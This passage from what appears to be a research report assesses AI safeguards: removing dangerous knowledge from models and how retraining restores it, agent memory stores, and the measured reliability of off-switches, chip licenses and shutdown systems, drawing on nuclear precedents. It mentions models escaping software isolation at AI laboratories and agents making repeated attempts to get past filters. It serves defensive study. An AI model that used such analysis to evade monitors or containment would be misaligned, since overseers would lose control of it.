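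- **Labeled as another subject.** The software switches off the reserved weights, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- **Unlabeled.** All the weights take part, and all can change.

After training, the team set the reserved weights to zero. At any given level of general ability, the model was worse at predicting biology text than models trained without the biology articles. It also kept more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than a model trained without those subjects. The method caused a small loss of general ability, equivalent to wasting 5% or 6% of the training computation.

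Gradient routing can work better than removing articles from the training data because labels are never perfect, and an article on farming or medicine may contain a lot of biology. According to Shilov and colleagues, one classifier for hazardous biology catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flags are hazardous, and using it removes over 8% of the training data. Once the reserved weights specialize in a subject, unlabeled text on that subject tends to change those weights more than the others. To measure this, they trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After removal, the model's Spanish was only as good as if it had trained on 965,000 of those tokens, less than 1% of them.

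A follow-up, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), gives each sensitive subject its own removable module. Its 800-million-parameter model has separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. A developer could give a vaccine laboratory the version with virology and everyone else the version without it. Four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run. Training a separate model for each combination would take far more computation, and training only the five versions that the study compared would take five times as much as the single run.

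Roland and colleagues measure the effect of removal by comparison with an ordinary model:

compute ratio = training after which the ordinary model predicted the text equally well ÷ its full training

A ratio of 1 means nothing was lost, and 0 would mean the model had learned nothing useful for that text. In a test on children's stories, the ratio averaged 0.95 for topics the model should keep and was 0.61 for one removed topic, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without that topic. Even successful removal leaves a high ratio because general knowledge of English helps a model predict text on any subject, so the ratio can't show whether a model has lost a dangerous skill.

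In the test with real subjects, with half the labels hidden, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.85 for filtering and 0.60 for the modules. The gap between kept and removed subjects widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. The team doesn't know how later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would affect the separation.

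*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the method to behavior. During reinforcement learning, the model has two adapters, one of which is removable. When the developer detects unwanted behavior in an example, training updates only the removable adapter and doubles the strength of the update to keep the total effect of training the same.

### How quickly removed knowledge returns

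Someone who has a model's weights can train it on the missing subject. The table compares tests of this.

| Test | Model size | Retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, reserved weights | 254 million | 92 million tokens of biology | As good at biology text as the ordinary model |
| Shilov and colleagues, conventional unlearning | 254 million | 13 million tokens of biology | As good at biology text as the ordinary model |
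| Roland and colleagues, removable modules | Up to 5 billion | About 0.5 million tokens | Recovery smaller in larger models |
| Marosi and Antal, filtered text | 7 billion | 2.1% of the tokens the ordinary model had needed | Half the gap in accuracy closed |

The first result is encouraging because an attacker needed two-thirds as much biology text as the full training text contained (about 137 million tokens) to restore what the model had lost. A model trained without biology and related subjects took just as long to recover.

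Marosi and Antal show that part of a skill can return much sooner than all of it. They removed 97% of the text on Rust, a programming language, from a model's training. Of the Rust functions the model then wrote, 18% compiled, meaning the code was at least valid, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. They then continued the training on unfiltered text. After 13% of the model's training tokens, 37% of its functions compiled, compared with 41% for an ordinary model that had also continued training. An attacker might need to recover only half the lost ability, so the time to full recovery overstates the protection.

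Roland and colleagues also summarize two earlier studies. Rathi and Radford filtered medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and restored it with less than 0.2% of the original number of training tokens. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters resisted retraining, but they retrained with only 0.055% of the original number of tokens. Roland and colleagues say their own small test represents a limited adversary, and that more data would probably restore part of the knowledge even in a filtered model.

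For a frontier model, even these small percentages require considerable hardware. If GPT-6 Astra took 100,000 chips and four to six months to train, 0.2% of the work would occupy 200 chips for the same time, and 13% would occupy 13,000. These are rough extrapolations from much smaller models, but they suggest that removing knowledge and limiting which machines can run the model could reinforce each other, since a thief who could run the stolen model on eight chips might need hundreds to restore what its developer had removed.

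### Working out or looking up what is missing

A capable reasoning model might work out the missing knowledge without any retraining. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games without checks. At the first check in a new game, these models ranked the move that was actually played as the top legal reply in 65–68% of cases, compared with 68–71% for models with full training. They had learned most of what makes a good reply from the rest of chess. Another model was shown replies to check but never trained on them. It gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check because it hadn't inferred that check changes which moves are legal.

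Some skills did not emerge at all. A model of chemical formulas, trained without examples of closing rings of atoms, gave the correct closing symbol a probability of 0.0004. But two training steps with the missing examples raised this to 0.36, so the model had already learned almost everything else the skill required.

How far this applies to weapons depends on the kind of knowledge involved. A model can infer general principles from neighboring subjects, and removing virology leaves plenty of biology and chemistry to reason from, but it can't deduce the result of an unpublished experiment or which of several plausible laboratory conditions works. The tests may also understate the problem, because they measured immediate predictions, while a frontier model can reason for hours, write programs and test its guesses.

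Looking the information up is even easier. Shilov and colleagues expect that their method, like data filtering, would not stop a user who pastes dangerous documents into the prompt. An agent with a search tool could find them by itself. A company can restrict and log searches on its own servers, and a user without expertise may not know which documents to provide. Neither obstacle would stop someone who has the weights and an internet connection. Removal is therefore most useful for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, and for hosted models whose operator controls what they can read.

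Developers also have to know what to remove. Gradient routing needs a list of subjects before training starts, so knowledge that is recognized as dangerous only later will already be spread through the other weights. Developers can delete facts from an external database later, but only facts that the training process put there. Many subjects also have both good and bad uses. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

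All the removal tests used models far below frontier scale. Mistral Large 4 has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest model with removable modules, and about 4,000 times as many as the one that had its biology knowledge removed. Engram is closer in size, but its published gains are in performance. Larger models show a wider gap between what they keep and what they lack, so removal appears to work better on them, but they also need a smaller share of their training to close the gap. Marosi and Antal argue that general progress causes both trends, because a better model learns more from specialist text and needs less of it to catch up. If they are right, removal still holds an ability back, but an attacker will need less data to restore it as models improve.

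### Agents' saved records

An agent can regain knowledge that was removed from its model by taking notes. If it reads about a dangerous technique online and saves a summary, later sessions can use the summary even though the weights contain nothing on the subject. Keeping the notes in a separate store lets an operator read them, block access to some of them or erase them without retraining the model.

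*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes further by keeping facts, events and rules for behavior in three separate stores. In the paper's example, a user with asthma asks about taking ibuprofen for a headache. The agent has saved a warning that ibuprofen can trigger asthma symptoms, a report that the user's friend took it and felt better, and a rule to recommend common painkillers. If all three are in one store, the agent may retrieve the friend's story and the rule but miss the warning.

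Their system works as follows:

1. A language model splits each conversation into small records and gives each one a title, a date and a type. A second check looks for anything it missed.
2. The system compares each new record only with others of the same type, so a single event can't overwrite a fact.
3. A separate map records how facts, events and rules relate to one another.
4. When a question arrives, the system decides how many records to fetch from each store, then follows the map to find related ones.

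It avoided false memories in 89.5% of test cases, 28 percentage points more than earlier methods, but its updates to existing records were correct only 71.5% of the time. Ha and colleagues also examined cases in which a system answered even though the conversation contained too little evidence. In 97.7% of them, the error arose when the system wrote the record. An operator who wants to catch bad records should therefore check them as the agent saves them.

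These tests concern accuracy rather than security, but the same divisions would be useful in an emergency. An operator who suspected that someone had planted instructions could block the store of rules and leave the facts available. Deleting a single bad record may not be enough, since other records may repeat its content, but the map would help to find those derived from it.

*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (Roynard, 2026) proposes attaching a source, a date and supporting evidence to every fact. An operator could then find and remove everything that came from a compromised website. But Roynard designed the system to preserve history. A new fact replaces an old one without deleting it, and a permanent log records every change to the agent's memories. The log would help investigators, but an operator who had to erase dangerous information would also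 need a way to remove it from the log and any backups. Roynard is an independent researcher whose case rests partly on comments in online forums.

Letting records fade automatically is a poor substitute for erasing them. Roynard describes a database that gives events a half-life of 7 days, facts 69 days and learned procedures 693 days. A dangerous procedure would still have half its weight after almost two years, while useful facts would fade much sooner.

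Adding a correction is unreliable too. Roynard reports that every system scored below 0.05 at resolving contradictions between records on a benchmark of very long histories. An agent that finds both a false record and its correction may well use the false one, so the operator should delete the false record or block access to it. Deletion only affects the store, so if the company has already trained a newer model on the agent's conversations, that model's weights may still contain the same information.

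## How reliable the safeguards are known to be

A safeguard can fail to work in an emergency, which safety engineers call a failure on demand, or act when nothing is wrong, which they call a spurious trip. For example, an operator who deletes a dangerous record may miss a backup copy, and a licensed chip may lock during legitimate work. Engineers have measured both kinds of failure for decades in chemical plants and nuclear reactors, but hardly anyone has measured either for AI fail-safes.

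### Failure on demand and proof testing

The main standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. A companion, IEC 61511, applies it to chemical plants and similar sites. For a safeguard that seldom has to act, engineers estimate the average probability that it will fail on demand and use that figure to assign it one of four safety integrity levels. According to *Proof Testing* (Green, 2016), a level 1 safeguard fails between once in 10 and once in 100 demands. Each further level is ten times stricter, so a level 4 safeguard fails between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands.

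A switch that has stuck closed looks just like a working one until someone tries to open it. Engineers therefore operate their safeguards on purpose at regular intervals, which they call proof testing. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* takes a simplified formula from the standard (HSE is the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator):

average failure on demand = dangerous failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

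The division by two is needed because a failure happens, on average, halfway between two tests. If the switch that disconnects an AI server's cables sticks once in 100 years and is tested yearly, it would fail about once in 200 demands, which is level 2. With monthly tests, it would fail once in 2,400 demands, which is level 3.

The formula holds only for safeguards that have to act once a year or less, which probably includes an emergency shutdown of a data center. For safeguards in constant use, such as a program that checks every action an agent takes, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead.

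Proof tests also miss things. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* notes that some parts, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions, cannot survive a test. Guillotine's immolation level has the same problem. HSE also warns that a test may overlook failures in redundant channels, as could happen with the embedded off-switch. A tester could check that a chip does not work without a license, but one good block is enough to stop the chip, so it would pass even if the other 9,999 had failed. To test every block, the tester would have to license all the blocks except one, and repeat this for each block. At one second per block, that takes almost three hours per chip.

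False trips get less attention. Ye points out in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a false-trip rate, but neither standard gives a formula for calculating one.

### Two channels with a shared cause

Engineers often install two channels, each with its own sensor, logic and switch, so that either can stop the process. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million:

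1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Real failures are seldom independent. The same technician may service both channels badly, or both may contain the same faulty part. IEC 61508 allows for this with a factor called beta, the share of failures that have a common cause and disable all channels at once. If beta is 5%:

- common-cause failures: 5% × 1/1,000 = 50 in a million
- independent failures: (95% × 1/1,000)² = about 1 in a million

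The pair now fails about 51 times in a million demands. Adding more channels of the same kind would barely help, since 50 of those failures would remain.

Designers can also require two channels to agree before anything stops. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the standard's formulas for several such rules, which account for repair time. The table uses simpler arithmetic and shows results per million. It assumes that each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a real emergency and the same chance of tripping falsely.

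| Rule for stopping | Missed emergencies, all independent | Missed emergencies, 5% common cause | False trips, all independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two | 1 | 51 | 2,000 |
| Both of two | 2,000 | 1,950 | 1 |
| Any two of three | 3 | 53 | 3 |

Guillotine powers down if either its hypervisor or its console misses a heartbeat. It should therefore rarely run without supervision, but any fault in the wiring between them would also shut it down.

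### Ten thousand locks on one chip

Petrie's off-switch takes the "either of two" rule to an extreme. It has up to 10,000 blocks, and any one of them can spoil the chip's calculations. Suppose each has a one-in-a-million chance of locking falsely, and one false lock disables the chip:

chance that a chip locks falsely = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

In a cluster of 100,000 chips, about 1,000 would lock. The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, because nobody has built such a chip, and its effect depends on the period it covers. If it covers five years, a chip locks roughly every two days, which the cluster's operators would hardly notice among the other breakdowns. If it covers a month, 33 chips lock each day. If it applies to each license and every chip needs two licenses a day, a chip locks every 43 seconds and the cluster can't train anything.

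Far fewer off-switch chips would fail if each could work around one falsely locked block. Disabling a chip would then take two false locks, and only about five chips in 100,000 would have two. Manufacturers already sell chips with a few faulty cores switched off. This tolerance would give an attacker almost no advantage, since he would still have to defeat nearly all the other blocks.

Some defenses against attackers make false trips more likely. An attacker can disturb a chip's voltage to try to make it skip a security check. Petrie suggests adding detectors that reset a block's allowance to zero when they sense such a disturbance. But ordinary power supply faults can also disturb the voltage, and a detector that can't distinguish them from attacks would lock an honest owner's chips.

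The calculation also assumes that the blocks lock independently. If the signing service were down for longer than a license lasts, all 100,000 chips would stop at about the same time.

### The record of reactor shutdown systems

Nuclear reactor shutdown systems are among those with the best public records. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes a common American design. Two sets of logic circuits monitor the reactor's instruments, and each can open its own circuit breaker. Opening either breaker cuts power to the machinery that holds up the control rods, so the rods drop into the core and stop the reaction.

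Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* covers these systems from 1984 to 1995. It estimates that the automatic system fails in 22 of every million demands, which is within level 4, with a likely range of 6 to 57.

The analysts estimated this by examining about 15,000 reported events, counting how often individual components had failed, and combining the results in a fault tree, a diagram of all the combinations of failures that would defeat the system. Nobody could have measured it by waiting for failures, because the system is used too rarely. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally, lists 779 shutdowns of this kind in all US reactors since 2011, or about 50 a year. At that pace, a failure that happens once in 45,000 demands would take about 900 years to appear.

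Common causes accounted for about 95% of the estimated failures, close to the 50 out of 51 in the example above. Nearly half came from one pair of circuit cards, one in each set of logic circuits. In 1989 maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant, but the reactor was already shut down and staff found the fault before restarting it. In most earlier estimates the circuit breakers were the main weakness, but in the record they contributed less than 10%. Engineers who knew these systems well had misjudged the weakest part, so failure estimates for AI safeguards that have not been built deserve little confidence.

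The worry about breakers went back to the Salem plant in New Jersey. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Issue 75* reports that both breakers at one reactor failed to open on February 22, 1983, and again three days later. Poor maintenance had worn out the same part in each. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times, and their quick reaction on February 22 hid the fault. NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* adds that they acted within about three seconds that day, and that investigators looked into why the operators had stepped in and overlooked the failure of both breakers.

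The manual shutdown worked because it used separate relays in the same breakers, as *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* explains. The NRC then required the automatic system to use those relays too, and told plants to test each release mechanism independently. In the later record, manual shutdown cut the chance of failure by about 75%, mainly because its signal bypassed the weak circuit cards. A hand-operated disconnect that does not depend on the hypervisor could give an AI server a similar backup, but it would help only if somebody noticed the emergency in time.

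False trips are harder to count. Automatic systems triggered 464 of the 779 shutdowns in NukeWorker's tally and operators triggered the rest, but the tally doesn't separate false trips from real ones. Over the last five years, reactors have taken about 11 days on average to return to full power. In the 1980s, the owners of Westinghouse plants proposed new testing schedules that would make the shutdown system slightly less dependable but should cause fewer accidental trips, according to NRC's *Issue 112*.

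Reactors are an easier case than AI systems in one important way. Their shutdown systems respond to physical quantities, such as the water level in a steam generator, and everyone agrees that dropping the control rods is safe. An AI fail-safe may have to respond to a judgment about what a model intends.

### Locks on weapons and on paid features

Since the 1960s, the United States has fitted many of its nuclear weapons with coded locks called permissive action links. They are the closest precedent for a device that must stay unusable even in an enemy's hands. But governments keep the locks' failure rates secret, and there is no public case of a thief trying to unlock a stolen weapon. The decades without an unauthorized explosion may be due as much to the guards as to the locks.

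The weapons are also few, stay under guard and are locked nearly all the time. AI chips number in the millions, run continuously, and often belong to the person the lock is meant to stop. A lock that engages by mistake may go unnoticed for years on a weapon, but on a chip it interrupts somebody's work at once.

Commercial feature licensing has faced more attackers. Intel On Demand has no published failure rate, but Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining is known to have failed. Within weeks of introducing the limit in 2021, Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver that removed it from some cards. In 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that it said removed the limit completely. Both the manufacturer's mistake and one group's discovery defeated the limit on many cards at once. These failures are weak evidence of how a better-designed chip license would perform.

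### Deliberate attacks

An ordinary fault doesn't look for the weakest part of a system, and an attacker does. A failure rate from random faults therefore can't predict how often a safeguard will stop an attack. The chance of failure has two components:

chance of failure = chance that the attacker knows a way past + chance that he doesn't × ordinary failure rate

If there is a 2% chance that an attacker has found a flaw, the safeguard fails at least 20,000 times in a million, and reducing ordinary failures from 50 in a million to 1 barely changes the total. Every device with the same design shares the flaw, so beta is close to 100%. Mixing different kinds of security block, as Petrie recommends, reduces this problem more than adding blocks of one kind.

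An attacker can also keep trying. If one attempt in 10,000 gets past a filter and an agent makes 1,000 attempts a day, the agent has a 63% chance of getting through at least once within ten days. Limiting the number of attempts, or stopping the agent automatically after several suspicious ones, may therefore help more than a slightly better filter. The failures of software isolation at AI laboratories in 2026 show that models can find ways out, but calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the attempts that the isolation stopped.

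Ansari argues that hardware controls shouldn't have to be tamper-proof. He proposes a standard closer to international nuclear inspections, in which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. Engineers can calculate how well this would work if inspectors choose chips at random and always recognize tampering:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share tampered with)^number inspected

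If an owner has altered 1% of his chips, inspecting 300 gives a 95% chance of catching him. If he has altered only 8 chips out of a million, enough to run one stolen model, the same inspection has a 0.2% chance.

### Faults in large clusters

AI clusters break down so often that a fail-safe would constantly have to distinguish faults from threats. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report on a recurring training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and 78% of them came from hardware. The largest causes were the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory (22.9%) and devices on the servers' internal connections (18.0%). Faulty calculation by the GPUs caused 7.4%, and network switches and cables caused 5.3%. Because of one bug in the firmware of some solid-state drives, a growing number of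 them stopped accepting writes, which shows that firmware can also cause common-cause failures.

Meta's data imply a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of about 30 minutes for a cluster of that size. Network links alone could cause failures this often. In an example from *MCCL* (2026), 100,000 links that each last five years on average would have their first failure in less than half an hour.

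Broken hardware also needs replacing. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month. If those rates applied to each chip, a fixed set of 128 chips would need three to six secure replacements a month.

A chip can return a wrong result without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted or impossible numbers to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters had suddenly jumped to enormous values. Sabotage might look much the same. An embedded off-switch might too, because a chip with a few locked blocks could keep running and give wrong answers. The design should include a signed message that reports the lock, so that technicians don't spend days looking for a broken part.

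Checking for impossible values would catch little silent corruption. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-center GPU, using 63 small test programs and more than three million hours of simulator time. Only about 1% of the corrupted results were infinite or not valid numbers, while the rest looked like ordinary numbers.

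An operator who saw a chip slow down also couldn't tell from its speed whether it was faulty, congested or throttled. Slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, according to *MCCL*, and those from faulty hardware can last much longer.

Even a system that looks only for faults raises many false alarms. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, trained software to predict four kinds of GPU failure from signals such as temperature, power and memory errors in a cluster at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Depending on the kind of failure, between 22% and 67% of its warnings were correct, and it caught between 33% and 80% of the failures. The main difficulty was that a healthy GPU's readings also change with its workload. ByteDance later adjusted the system to give fewer but more accurate warnings of one memory fault, and 80% of those were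 correct.

Detecting dangerous AI behavior is harder than detecting failing chips. Sun and colleagues had repair records to learn from, and a failing chip doesn't hide its symptoms. In a cluster with 80 faults a day, a detector that mistook only 1% of them for attacks would raise about 290 false alarms a year. If there were one real attack a year, staff would probably have stopped taking the alarms seriously by then.

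The response to an unclear signal should therefore be easy to reverse. At Meta's failure rates, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about four network failures a day. Technicians could reconnect a Guillotine-style machine that disconnected itself after such a failure, but if each failure led a machine to damage its cables or destroy itself, the cluster would soon be unusable.

### The evidence for each mechanism

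The table ranks the mechanisms by the strongest kind of evidence for each. "Commercial use" means that companies use the technology for another purpose, such as speed or privacy.

| Mechanism | Strongest evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Use as a safeguard | In force since 2022, despite smuggling |
| Location reporting by chips | Use as a safeguard | Nvidia's service covers over 100,000 GPUs |
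| A developer's own off-switch | Use as a safeguard | OpenAI has a 30-minute rule for alarms |
| Limits on outgoing data | Use as a safeguard | Anthropic uses them against theft of weights |
| Encrypted weights with attestation | Commercial use | Cloud companies rent out protected machines |
| Model-specific chips | Commercial use | Taalas built one for speed, with a small model |
| Separate prefill and decode servers | Commercial use | AI companies split the work to cut costs |
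| Bandwidth limits between pods | Prototype | Researchers tested one on four chips |
| Separate process for an agent's actions | Prototype | Parallax blocked 277 of 280 harmful actions |
| Networks that need a key | Prototype | Small image networks failed without it |
| External database of facts | Prototype | Small language models used one |
| Detachable blocks of parameters | Prototype | Tests measured performance, not removal |
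| Weights reserved for one subject | Prototype | Tests removed subjects from small models |
| Separate stores for agents' records | Prototype | Tests measured accuracy, not security |
| Throttling | Simulation | Researchers simulated one older GPU |
| Chip license in firmware | Paper design | Some chips have the necessary features |
| Embedded off-switches | Paper design | Size estimates use published circuits |
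| Flexible guarantees (FlexHEG) | Paper design | The secure enclosure is still an open problem |
| On-chip counting of operations | Paper design | Existing counters are open to tampering |
| Fixed sets of chips | Paper design | Secure replacement is unsolved |
| Guillotine | Paper design | Some of its parts exist in other products |
| International register of chips | Paper design | A draft treaty describes it |
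| Chips that are impractical for training | Argument | Some current inference chips can train models |
| Cap on the number of copies | Argument | It depends on encryption or model-specific chips |

A high place in the table doesn't mean that a safeguard is reliable. Companies and governments use the first four, but there appear to be no published figures for how often any of them fails when needed or triggers by mistake. Ansari's ratings don't measure reliability either, since "currently deployable" means only that a working prototype or product exists. He gives that rating to software that recognizes AI training on cooperative customers' machines. The software has reached 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but if 1% of jobs were AI training and it misjudged 5% of training jobs and 5% of other jobs, 84% of the jobs it flagged would not be AI training. Nobody has systematically tested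 it on customers who disguise their work. Ansari also found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power consumption.

Parallax comes closest to publishing a failure rate. Taken at face value, its test result is a failure rate of about 1%, on the boundary between levels 1 and 2 of the industrial standard. A fair measurement would need new attacks from people who had no part in the design. The tests of removed knowledge measure how much retraining restores it, which is the effort an attack takes, not how often the safeguard fails. Ma and Forzani's simulation shows only how much throttling slows a chip when the throttling works.

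Testing for random failures is mostly a matter of repetition. To be 95% confident that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 demands, engineers need about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure. For one in a million, they need about three million. The tests would differ by mechanism:

- For chip licenses and off-switches, a manufacturer could build test chips, withhold licenses and count the chips that keep working. It could then run licensed chips for a year and count false locks. Simulated faults like those of Tung and colleagues would show which defects in a security block leave it open and which lock it.
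- For location checks, testers could place chips at known sites, relay their signals through other countries, and count how often the system accepts a false location or rejects a true one.
- A throttle would first need a real chip. Testers could then send thousands of commands under different workloads and measure how often the chip fails to slow down, or slows down without a command.
- For Guillotine and other designs that disconnect machines, testers could interrupt heartbeats, crash the hypervisor and jam switches at random times.
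- Bandwidth limits need teams that try to train a model across the barrier. The useful result would be the size of the best model they manage.

To test a tool that finds faulty servers, Salpekar and colleagues at Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in dozens of training jobs. The tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. A safety team could mix simulated attacks with such faults and count how many of each the detector misclassifies.

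Repeated tests can't show how well the safeguards resist deliberate attacks, because a million identical chips that all refuse may share the same undiscovered flaw. Independent teams would have to attack the hardware with a fixed budget and physical access. O'Gara and colleagues want protection that could extend to attackers with a state's resources. The most useful result would be a measure of the effort required, such as the months and dollars it took to unlock the first chip and how much less it took to unlock the next thousand.
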